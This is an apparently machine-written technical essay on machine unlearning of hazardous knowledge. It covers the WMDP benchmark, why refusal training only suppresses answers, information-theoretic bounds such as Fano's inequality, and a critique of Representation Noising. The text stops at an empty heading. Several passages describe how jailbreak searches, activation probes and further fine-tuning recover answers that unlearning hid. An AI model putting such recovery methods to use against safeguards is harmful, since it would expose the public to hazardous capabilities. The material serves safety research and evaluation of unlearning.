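# Information-theoretic guarantees for removing hazardous knowledge from trained models

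## Hazardous knowledge, unlearning and mutual information

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. It began as a response to privacy law, because when a person asks a company to delete their records, models trained on those records may still be influenced by them. Developers now also want to use unlearning on hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or skills that could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks. An information-theoretic guarantee is a proven limit on how much anyone could still learn about the removed knowledge from what is left.

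A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets the values of its weights, written θ, which often number in the billions. For every input, the model computes further numbers inside its layers, called activations, which together make up the representation Z of that input. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. Developers usually set the weights in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text and gives the model most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge as spread over many weights that also encode other knowledge, so a developer cannot look up the entry on anthrax and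 delete it.

### Why developers want the knowledge out

Pretraining text includes virology papers and write-ups of software exploits, and models have become good at using them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) collects warnings from model developers. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon reach the company's critical level for giving novices harmful help. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The developers were describing risks they could not exclude, and none reported an actual weapon. The concern is greater for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

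The usual safeguard is refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on examples of declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but gives no reason to think that the knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a refusal) still work on such models, and so does a little further fine-tuning. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the term behavioural suppression for blocking an output while possibly leaving the influence behind it recoverable.

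A small experiment in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. The researchers reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question until the model Yi-34B refused to answer. An automated jailbreak search then extracted the correct answers in under 50 steps, so the refusing model plainly still had them. The same search against a copy of the model that had undergone unlearning produced gibberish even after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are thin evidence, and gibberish under one kind of search falls far short of proving that the knowledge is gone.

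### What WMDP measures

To remove hazardous knowledge, a developer has to measure it, preferably without publishing instructions for causing harm. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) for this purpose. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The score is the share of correct answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page reproduces a sample question about which of four named proteins might make a bacterium more harmful.

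Specialists wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge itself. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible, for instance, is a precursor to developing new viruses, and a cyberweapon has components such as a payload and a trigger. The hope is that a model that loses the surrounding knowledge also loses the core. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works in biology, but it only covers question answering.

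An unlearning experiment on WMDP uses a forget set, the data whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, the data on which it must still perform well. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues used a method called CUT, which pushes the model's activations on forget-set text away from their old values and penalises any change on retain-set text. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell much more. The published version presents a method from the same family called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

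Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This seems fair if nobody has altered the model to lower its score. The inference is much weaker if someone has just trained the model to do badly on this material, because garbling the answers lowers the score as effectively as erasing the facts.

High scores are ambiguous too, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 90.0% on the biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity, with production safeguards off. The company still places the model below its own safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. xAI has an interest in that verdict, but Li and colleagues allowed for such a gap between score and verdict from the start.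 O'Brien and colleagues also stress that the biology questions test factual knowledge and do not directly test the ability to carry out an attack.

Models can also get some of the questions right by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They also showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the set, which left 868 that test knowledge more cleanly. The cybersecurity questions have a similar weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a question that asks what the "max_len" setting of a testing tool does, where the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. The paper also reports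 that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of 21 questions that an unlearned model answered better again after an attack, and in 14% of the 7 others. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of what looks like returning knowledge is returning skill at multiple-choice tests.

### Three attackers

Whether knowledge counts as gone also depends on who is looking for it, and with what access.

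A prompt-only attacker sends the model text and reads its replies, like any customer of a company that keeps its weights private. It makes no difference to this attacker whether the model lacks the knowledge or never outputs it. However, the defender cannot try every possible prompt, and Deeb and Roger note that other jailbreaks might succeed even when some fail.

An activation reader runs a copy of the model and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from frozen activations, here the answer to a hazardous question. Even if a model refuses every such question, its activations can still contain the answer, and a probe may recover it.

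A retrainer changes the weights by training the model further. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do this, and so can a customer whose provider sells fine-tuning as a service. That customer never sees the model's activations, so the attackers do not form a sequence in which each has all the access of the one before. The retrainer also supplies their own data, and some of what the model can do afterwards may come from that data rather than from knowledge that remained after unlearning.

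Security researchers usually classify attackers by access as black-box, gray-box or white-box. Shankar and colleagues count both reading activations and altering weights as white-box access. Distinguishing between the two is useful for guarantees, because a proof about the activations of a fixed model no longer applies once someone changes the weights that produce them.

### Entropy and mutual information on one question

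Take a single four-choice question and let S, the harmful variable, be the letter of the correct answer. Entropy measures the uncertainty about S:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible answers s, and p(s) is the probability of each. With four equally likely letters, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the answer, first whether it is either A or B, and then which of the two remaining letters it is.

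Now suppose that someone sees a representation Z. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains on average after seeing Z. If Z always rules out two wrong options and favours neither of the others, 1 bit remains. Mutual information is the difference:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Here the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when S and Z are independent, meaning that seeing Z does not change the probability of any answer.

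Two results make this quantity attractive to anyone who wants a guarantee. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out both. The data processing inequality concerns a guess Ŝ that someone computes from Z with no other source of information about S. In that case

I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;Z)

Processing a representation cannot add information about S, so the bound covers every reader (any procedure that tries to predict S from the representation), including probes of any size and methods not yet invented. But the bound holds only if the reader has no other source of information about S, so it does not cover someone who retrains the model on virology papers.

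Fano's inequality turns bits into error rates. Let P be the probability that the guess is wrong. With four options,

H(S|Ŝ) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂ 3

where H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. The reasoning is short. To clear up what is still uncertain about S after the guess, first ask whether the guess is right, which resolves at most H₂(P) bits. Only if it is wrong, a fraction P of the time, does any uncertainty remain, and then it is spread over at most three letters.

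### What a tenth of a bit allows

Suppose that after unlearning, only 0.1 of the original 2 bits about the answer remains in Z. By the data processing inequality, any guess from Z leaves at least 1.9 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so H₂(P) + P log₂ 3 must be at least 1.9. The smallest P that satisfies this is about 0.58, so the best possible reader could be right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

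| Bits left about the answer | Highest accuracy that Fano's inequality allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 100% |

Accuracy climbs steeply at the start, so removing 95% of the information removes far less than 95% of the advantage over guessing. The 42% is also attainable. A reader that is right 42% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to land on any of the three wrong letters, has almost exactly 0.1 bit. (A looser version of the inequality, common in textbooks, would allow 55% here and is of little use with only four options. It allows 50% even when no information remains at all.)

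The same 0.1 bit can also be concentrated in a few questions. Suppose Z reveals the full answer to one question in twenty and nothing about the rest. The average is still 0.1 bit, and accuracy is only about 29%. But an attacker who can tell which answers have leaked knows those answers with certainty. If one of them is the missing step in a protocol, the leak could do serious harm even though the mutual information, which is an average, is low.

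Leaks can also add up across queries. A bound of 0.1 bit on one representation covers only one query, and an attacker may rephrase the question and try again. If errors were independent across phrasings, the most common answer from fifty queries, each 42% accurate, would be the right letter more than nine times in ten. Errors on rephrased questions surely overlap in practice, so the real gain would be smaller, but a small bound on a single query does not rule it out.

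Fano's inequality can also convert a test score into a minimum amount of information. If the four letters are correct equally often, Zephyr-7B's score of 65.5% on the biology questions means that its answers carried at least 0.52 bit per question about the correct letter. Its score of 29.3% after unlearning implies at least 0.007 bit. These lower bounds don't limit how much information the activations or weights contain, and a model that refuses every question could still contain all 2 bits for each one.

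Guessable questions also distort the floor. Picking the longest option is correct 46% of the time, which yields about 0.15 bit without any knowledge of biology, more than the leak in the worked example. Even a model with no knowledge of biology will represent the lengths of the options it reads, so I(S;Z) = 0 is the wrong requirement for such a question. A sensible standard would count only the information the model adds to the text of the question, or would use only questions that are practically impossible to guess, as Deeb and Roger do when they define removal as zero mutual information between the answer and the weights.

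The claim that "no information remains" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the information might be, who might extract it, and how much can be ignored. A proof for one set of choices may be worthless for another. Which version of the claim would justify saying that the knowledge is gone?

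## Where information can remain: outputs, activations and weights

A developer who reports that S has been removed from a model may mean that it is gone from the outputs, the activations or the weights. Suppose S is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO). The output claim is that the text the model produces no longer reveals the year. The activation claim is that a probe cannot find the year in the values the model computes internally. The weight claim is that nobody who holds the weights can work out the year from them by any method, including further training. A model computes its outputs from its activations, so if the activations contain no information about S, the outputs contain none either. However, the activations can still contain information about S when the outputs do not.

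Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale, from behavioural suppression through "representation-level attenuation" to "true forgetting". They argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting because some people looking for it will have the weights. No method in their survey reliably achieves true forgetting.

### A quiet output

A very small network makes the gap between outputs and activations easy to see. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each network compressed 16 features into four numbers. They then froze the compressing half and trained the other half to keep the output for one feature, B, close to zero.

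The researchers measured how well B's output separated inputs with B from inputs without it. Their score is the chance that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppression lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.50. Restoring one number, the constant that the network adds just before B's output, raised the score back to 0.82. The four compressed numbers still contained B because the compressing half of the network was frozen during suppression. When that half could change as well, restoring the constant no longer worked, and a simple probe did hardly better than guessing.

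A very small output can also be informative. In a version with a smoother output function, suppression shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its size, but the score stayed at 0.85 because the outputs kept their order. A language model could likewise give the right answer a very low probability that is still slightly higher than that of each wrong answer. The generated text would not reveal the answer, but anyone who could see the probabilities could identify it. Even a claim about outputs therefore has to specify which outputs it covers.

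### How the last layer can hide an answer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that the last layer of a language model can hide information that the earlier layers still provide. At each step the model turns the context C (the prompt and the text so far) into a representation Z, here the activations just before the last layer. The last layer multiplies Z by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, which gives one score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token, O, from them:

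C → Z → WZ + b → O

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the output. For a direction v of length 1, let ε be the smallest number such that moving Z by v changes every score by the same amount, give or take ε. If ε = 0, moving Z along v does not affect the output.

Now suppose that the model encodes the answer along v. Any representation can be split up as

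Z = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average representation, and μ_S is how far the answer S shifts Z along v on average. The rest of the variation along v is ζ, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. The theorem assumes that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are jointly independent of C and S. It then gives two bounds:

I(S;Z) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;O|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

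The units are nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). N(μ_S) is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is normally distributed. I(S;O|C) is the information the token adds about S for someone who already knows the context.

The lower bound holds because a reader can measure how far Z lies along v, which gives the signal μ_S plus the noise ζ. The reader learns more when the signal is larger relative to the noise. The upper bound holds because switching from one answer to another changes every token's score by the same amount, apart from a remainder of at most ε times the shift in μ_S. Only this remainder affects the probabilities, so they barely change when it is small.

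For example, let μ_S be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and let τ be 1. The representation then contains at least 1.66 bits about S. With ε = 0.01 the output reveals at most 0.0013 bits, and with ε = 0 it reveals none. The lower bound does not depend on ε, so changing the last layer cannot reduce it. A developer can reach ε = 0 by replacing W with W(I − vvᵀ), which discards the part of Z along v before scoring, but an attacker with the weights can attach a different last layer.

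The assumptions have two problems. First, a language model computes Z from C without extra randomness, so ζ cannot vary and also be independent of C. Second, fixing the context usually fixes the correct answer too, and then I(S;O|C) is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. Removing C from the theorem solves both problems. If ζ and ξ are jointly independent of S, the same proof gives I(S;O) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S). This condition is still demanding, because it requires the answer to affect Z only along a single direction. If the answer also affects Z along other directions, the last layer's output must not depend on those directions either.

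The lower bound is also uninformative for multiple-choice questions. With four possible answers, μ_S takes at most four values, so its entropy power is zero and the bound reduces to I(S;Z) ≥ 0. But Z can still contain most of the information about the answer. If four equally likely answers are placed along v, with neighbours four noise standard deviations apart, picking the answer nearest to Z is correct about 97% of the time. By Fano's inequality, Z then contains at least 1.7 of the 2 possible bits about the answer, even though the output can reveal none.

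So a model can completely suppress an answer without erasing it. The theorem does not show whether actual unlearning methods produce such models, but probing experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that they often come close.

### Why weights need their own definition

The absence of a fact from a model's activations does not guarantee its absence from the weights, because activations depend on the input. Deeb and Roger note that probes have low accuracy on models treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP project, yet jailbreaks still extract answers from those models. In principle, a model could retrieve a fact only when the prompt contains a certain password. Its activations on every other prompt would contain no trace of the fact, so a guarantee about those activations would hold even though the weights still stored it.

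Deeb and Roger therefore define removal in terms of the weights. If U is the unlearning procedure and θ the weights after training, U removes the answer S exactly when

I(U(θ);S) = 0

For example, the WHO was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Suppose the developer flips a fair coin before training and sets the date in every training document to 1948 for heads or 1949 for tails. The developer then trains the model, applies U and hands over the weights. The weights will vary between repetitions anyway because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents. The definition requires this variation to be independent of the coin, so that someone who studies the weights still gives each year a probability of one half. Without unlearning, they could recover the full bit from the weights of a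 model that had learned the date.

The repetitions are essential because mutual information describes quantities that vary. A single fixed set of weights has zero entropy, so it has zero mutual information with everything. Even a model that answers "1948" every time would pass a test for zero mutual information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *How much do language models memorize?*, because a single model and a single dataset gave them no probabilities from which to calculate an entropy. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, treat the information between weights and data as a property of the whole process of sampling data and training on it. The statement "these weights contain no information about S" therefore describes the process that produced the weights.

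Morris and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to a single model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a model has memorised the text to the extent that having the model makes that program shorter. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimate it from the probability the model gives to the text. The estimate works well for measuring ordinary memorisation, and they used it to find that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. But it is a poor test of unlearning, because a method can lower a text's probability by suppressing the text without removing the information from the weights.

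Repeating pretraining many times to check one date is impractical. Teaching one model many invented facts, such as the birthdays of people who do not exist, takes less compute. Each fact has its own coin flip, so a single run supplies many trials. Deeb and Roger built such a dataset. For real facts, they retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test whether the model also recovers others.

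### What zero information guarantees

Let A stand for everything the attacker has besides the weights, such as textbooks, other models and training data. Every attack, including further training, computes a guess Ŝ from U(θ), A and perhaps some random numbers. The data processing inequality then gives

I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;U(θ),A)

If the right-hand side is zero, the guess is independent of the answer. Even with unlimited computing power, the attacker can do no better than always naming the most likely option, which is right half the time in the WHO example. Unlike a bound on activations alone, this bound also covers an attacker who retrains the model on virology papers, because the papers are part of A.

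The right-hand side splits into two parts:

I(S;U(θ),A) = I(S;A) + I(S;U(θ)|A)

I(S;A) measures how much the attacker already knows about the answer, and no change to the model can reduce it. For example, someone who owns a history of the WHO, or who saved a copy of the model from before unlearning, already has the date. I(S;U(θ)|A) measures how much the weights add to that knowledge, and a developer should want it to be zero.

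The definition I(U(θ);S) = 0 is slightly different because it leaves out A. It can hold even when an attacker who initially knows nothing about S can recover it by combining the weights with other information. The one-time pad, a classic encryption method, is a simple example. Let S be 0 for 1948 and 1 for 1949, and let K be a second fair coin flip, independent of S. The weights store S XOR K, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who holds K can recover S by XORing K with the stored bit.

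| S | K | Bit in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. If the stored bit is 0, S is 0 in one row and 1 in another, so the weights alone reveal nothing about S, and I(U(θ);S) = 0. The key K alone also reveals nothing about S. Together, the weights and K determine S, since S is 0 exactly when the stored bit equals K. The guarantee therefore requires S to be independent of the weights and the attacker's other knowledge jointly, not just of each separately.

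Ordinary training is unlikely to encrypt a fact by accident, but an unlearning method that hides facts under random noise could have the same weakness, with the noise acting as K. If the developer published the code and random seed so that others could reproduce the result, an attacker could regenerate the noise and subtract it.

Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require zero information, since it may be enough to make the knowledge very hard to reach. They aim for zero anyway because developers have repeatedly overestimated how hard the knowledge is to reach. This aim seems right for open-weight models, because a developer who misjudges the difficulty cannot take the model back.

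### Documents, facts and abilities

So far, S has been a single fact. Developers also talk about removing particular documents or whole abilities, and removing one of these can leave the others in the model.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, distinguish the influence of particular documents from the knowledge in them. They use "untraining" for producing a model like one that never trained on the examples in a forget set, and "unlearning" for producing a model like one that never trained on any example of the same concept, including examples the developer failed to list. In their example, a dataset of shapes contains many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the others,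 but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it does no better on any circle or star than a model trained on no circles or stars.

Most hazardous knowledge probably resembles the circles. If fifty papers describe a laboratory method and the forget set contains one of them, perfect untraining may change almost nothing. The usual test for untraining is whether an attacker can tell that a document was in the training data. A model can pass this test and still know the document's whole content from other sources. Rosati and colleagues make the same point in terms of information. Weights can be fully independent of a harmful dataset that was never used in training, even though the model has learned from safe data much of what the harmful task requires. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from privacy. A developer retrains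 a model without one person's records, but a user then supplies that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers their health status from what it learned about similar people.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction but want to reserve the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. By their standard, WMDP measures what they call capability suppression rather than unlearning, because low scores on its questions do not correspond to deleting any defined part of the training data.

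Removing a fact raises the question of which of its consequences must also be removed. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The same problem affects the coin experiment. Suppose the training data mentions the WHO's 75th anniversary in 2023, and the coin changes only the explicit founding date. The anniversary is then the same in every run, so the weights can pass the test even though the model can still work out the founding date by subtracting 75 from 2023. The coin has to change everything that depends on the date. For a scientific fact connected to many others, it may be impossible to identify everything that depends on it.

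Abilities fit the definition least well, because there is often no alternative answer to select by coin flip. Deeb and Roger note that their test does not cover abilities such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent facts. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general abilities from their definition. A vision model's ability to detect edges, for instance, may come from so many images that there is no natural set to leave out. A model can also keep an ability after it stops reproducing the examples it learned from. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems. If a developer blocked its answers to those problems, the model might still use the reasoning it had learned to solve other hard problems.

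Some dangerous abilities depend on arbitrary facts, such as the exact commands that industrial software accepts, and removing those facts would make the ability much less useful. But a model learns to troubleshoot failed experiments from ordinary biology, and there may be no list of documents or facts whose removal would take away the dangerous uses of that skill and leave the rest.

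## Information bottlenecks: compressing the harmful variable away

A model's activations are easier to work on than its weights, because a developer can add a term to the training objective that penalises information about the harmful variable S in the activations. This penalty comes from research on lossy compression, where the goal is to keep the part of a signal that matters and discard the rest.

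### Three objectives

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek described this trade in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999). An encoder turns an input X into a representation Z. It should discard as much of X as possible while Z still predicts the useful variable Y:

minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The constant β sets how many bits of compression the developer will give up for one bit of prediction. Z cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so if β is 1 or less, discarding everything is optimal.

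Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) reversed the problem in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. Here someone wants to publish data X without exposing a private fact S that correlates with it. The published version Z must keep at least R bits about the data while revealing as little as possible about S:

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

Fair representation learning specifies both a variable to hide and a variable to keep. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) started this line of work with *Learning Fair Representations*. A lender, for example, might want to predict whether applicants will repay a loan from a representation that does not reveal their sex. In terms of information, the objective is

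minimise I(S;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

Suppose X consists of three independent fair coin flips: the harmful S, the useful Y, and W, which is neither. The table shows what an ideal encoder keeps under each objective when β = 2 and R is one bit less than X contains. In the last column, Y and S are instead the same flip.

| Objective | Kept when Y and S are independent | Kept when Y and S are the same |
|---|---|---|
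| Information bottleneck | Y | S |
| Privacy funnel | Two bits that reveal nothing about S | One bit that reveals nothing about S |
| Fair representation | Y, with or without W | S |

The information bottleneck discards everything that does not help predict Y. It does not protect against a harmful variable S that does help, because S does not appear in its objective. The privacy funnel protects S but may make the representation less useful. Its two bits could be W and Y XOR S, which together give no information about Y to someone who doesn't know S. Fair representation learning trades bits about S directly for bits about Y at the rate β, so in the last column it would discard S if β were below 1.

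For hazardous knowledge, the fair objective is the closest match, where Y is whatever the model should still predict. I(S;Z) is hard to compute because the representation of a single token can have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows their joint distribution. Developers therefore train on bounds on I(S;Z) instead.

### Which bounds can support a guarantee

A guarantee that little information remains needs an upper bound on I(S;Z). The most familiar bound points the other way. Train a decoder q(s|z) to predict S from Z, and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q for the correct answer. Then

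I(S;Z) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy

A decoder's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the information Z contains about S, because no decoder can have a cross-entropy below H(S|Z), the uncertainty about S that remains given Z. On a four-choice question, a cross-entropy of 1.4 bits shows that Z contains at least 0.6 of the 2 bits about the answer. A cross-entropy of 2 bits gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any representation, so Z may still contain information that the decoder was too weak to extract.

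Cleverer estimators have the same limitation. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Information Bottleneck*, quote a general bound of this type. For any function g of two variables A and B,

I(A;B) ≥ E[g(A,B)] − E′[exp(g(A,B) − 1)]

where E averages over real pairs and E′ over pairs drawn independently. Searching for a better g raises the bound but never turns it into an upper bound. Lower bounds are fine for the useful variable, because raising a lower bound on I(Z;Y) guarantees more information about Y. Reducing a lower bound on I(S;Z) may only make the information harder for one decoder to find.

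An upper bound requires a reference distribution r(z), such as a standard Gaussian (normal) distribution, which the developer fixes before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖r) is the average of log(p/r) under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Averaged over inputs, it splits into two parts:

E[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The left side compares r with the representations that one input can produce. The last term compares r with the pool of representations from all inputs. Since that term is never negative, the left side is at least I(X;Z). Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, derive their bound on the information about a forget set this way. If S can affect Z only through X, the data processing inequality completes the chain:

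I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

To compute the right side, the developer needs an encoder with random noise of known density. If Z = f(X) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and r is the distribution of the noise alone, the divergence is ‖f(x)‖²/2σ² nats. Certifying a bound of 0.1 bit would limit any reader to 42% accuracy on a four-choice question, but it requires the average ‖f(x)‖² to be at most about 0.14σ². Llama-2-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers per layer, so the typical signal in each number would have to be at most about 0.6% of σ.

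Such a representation reveals almost nothing about the input, including its harmless parts. A developer could apply the penalty only to hazardous text. Alternatively, *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses the identity I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) to reward the encoder for keeping information unrelated to S. The resulting bound includes H(X|S), the entropy of the input once S is known. Training can ignore this term because it is constant, but a certificate would need its value.

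The guarantee also depends on the noise, so it doesn't hold against someone who can remove that noise. A user who can repeat a query gets a fresh draw each time and can average the noise away, and anyone with the weights can run f without adding noise.

A further problem is that hazardous answers usually come from the weights, not the prompt. In the earlier experiment, where a coin flip sets the World Health Organization's founding date in the training documents, a model could produce the same representation for every prompt, and that representation could spell out the date. I(X;Z) would then be zero because Z would not depend on X, yet anyone could read the answer from Z.

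The fixed reference solves this problem. Putting the pair (X, θ) in place of X in the identity above gives

I(S;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|x,θ) ‖ r(z))]

where the average now also runs over the training runs for both outcomes of the coin. A representation that spells out the date cannot be close to the same r in both cases. The bound therefore covers stored knowledge if the developer chooses r before the coin flip, while a low value of I(X;Z) alone does not.

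### What samples cannot show

McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, with N samples, no method that works for every distribution can certify with high confidence more than on the order of log N bits of entropy or mutual information. This limit applies if a developer skips the noisy encoder and instead estimates the information from a large sample of activations.

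The reason resembles the birthday problem. In 10,000 samples from 5 billion equally likely values, the chance of any value appearing twice is about 1%. A sample without repeats looks the same as one from a far larger set, so a method that must be right in both cases cannot report more than log₂ of 5 billion, or about 32 bits, of entropy. This limit doesn't matter for a four-choice answer with 2 bits of entropy, but it is a serious problem for Moyer and colleagues' bound. A certificate would need a lower bound on H(X|S), and a page of text can easily have hundreds of bits of entropy.

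Upper bounds from samples alone are even less promising. If an unknown table assigns one of four letters S at random to every possible representation Z, then Z determines S and I(S;Z) is 2 bits. But in a sample where no representation appears twice, the letters are indistinguishable from independent random draws. An upper bound that holds for every distribution must allow for such a table, so it cannot rule out 2 bits. A tighter bound requires some knowledge of how the model produces Z, such as the density of the noise.

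Ordinary language models add no noise to their activations, so for a given text, p(z|x) is concentrated at a single point and its divergence from a Gaussian is infinite. Almudévar and Ortega encounter this problem in their derivation and replace the deterministic encoder with a Gaussian one. I(X;Z) is finite for text but may be impossible to reduce in small steps. If every text has different activations, Z identifies the text and I(X;Z) equals H(X). Moving the activations closer together doesn't reduce I(X;Z) until some of them coincide.

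### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, applied these ideas to language models. Their method, RepNoise, is meant to stop an attacker who has the weights from training a model to answer harmful requests. They aim to remove information about harmful text from the activations so that further training has less to build on. The loss has three parts:

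loss = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's normal behaviour. The ascent term is the same loss on harmful answers, subtracted so that training makes them less likely. The noise term is the divergence D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) on harmful text, where r is a standard Gaussian. The training data pairs each harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal. RepNoise applies the noise and ascent terms at every layer and skips the words the two versions share, so it does not scramble the question.

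A theorem is supposed to explain why this slows an attacker down. It builds on a model of training by Achille and colleagues, which estimates the probability of getting from starting weights θ₀ to harmful weights θ*. In simplified form,

probability ≈ exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)) × reachability

L is the loss on harmful text. Reachability adds up the possible training paths, giving less weight to those with large gradients (the slopes that training follows). According to the theorem, the starting weights that minimise I(X;Z) also minimise this probability. The proof's reasoning is that low I(X;Z) forces low information about the harmful text, which means a high starting loss, and that a high loss makes the harmful weights harder to reach.

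Several steps in the proof are weak. To reach the simplified formula, Rosati and colleagues drop the random part of training and a term for how gradients spread out, which they say might play a major role. They cite a theorem that raising the loss lowers the information, but the proof also needs the converse, which they assume. Finally, a higher starting loss L(θ₀) makes the first factor larger and so raises the probability, and the proof does not show that reachability falls enough to compensate.

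Even a correct proof would only identify the best starting weights. It would not give the recovery time (the number of training updates an attacker needs) for a given number of bits. In 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed that low information does not in general imply slow relearning.

#### Replacing the divergence

The noise term in the formula would give an upper bound on I(X;Z) if the model had a noisy encoder. The code replaces the divergence in that term with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the appendix, Rosati and colleagues explain that they lack the true distribution of harmful representations and that the divergence is not a proper distance. MMD compares two sets of samples by measuring how similar their members are within and between the sets. Here, one set is a batch of activations on harmful text, and the other is fresh Gaussian noise.

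The bound no longer holds after this step. The divergence on the left side of the earlier identity equals I(X;Z) plus the distance between the pooled activations and the noise. MMD measures only the pooled distance, so it omits I(X;Z), the term the method is supposed to reduce. Suppose a network maps each of a million harmful texts to its own fixed point, and the points together form a Gaussian cloud that matches the noise. The MMD would be close to zero, yet each activation would still identify its text. The appendix contains no bound relating MMD to mutual information, and the secret table shows why none could hold for every network.

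#### The first results

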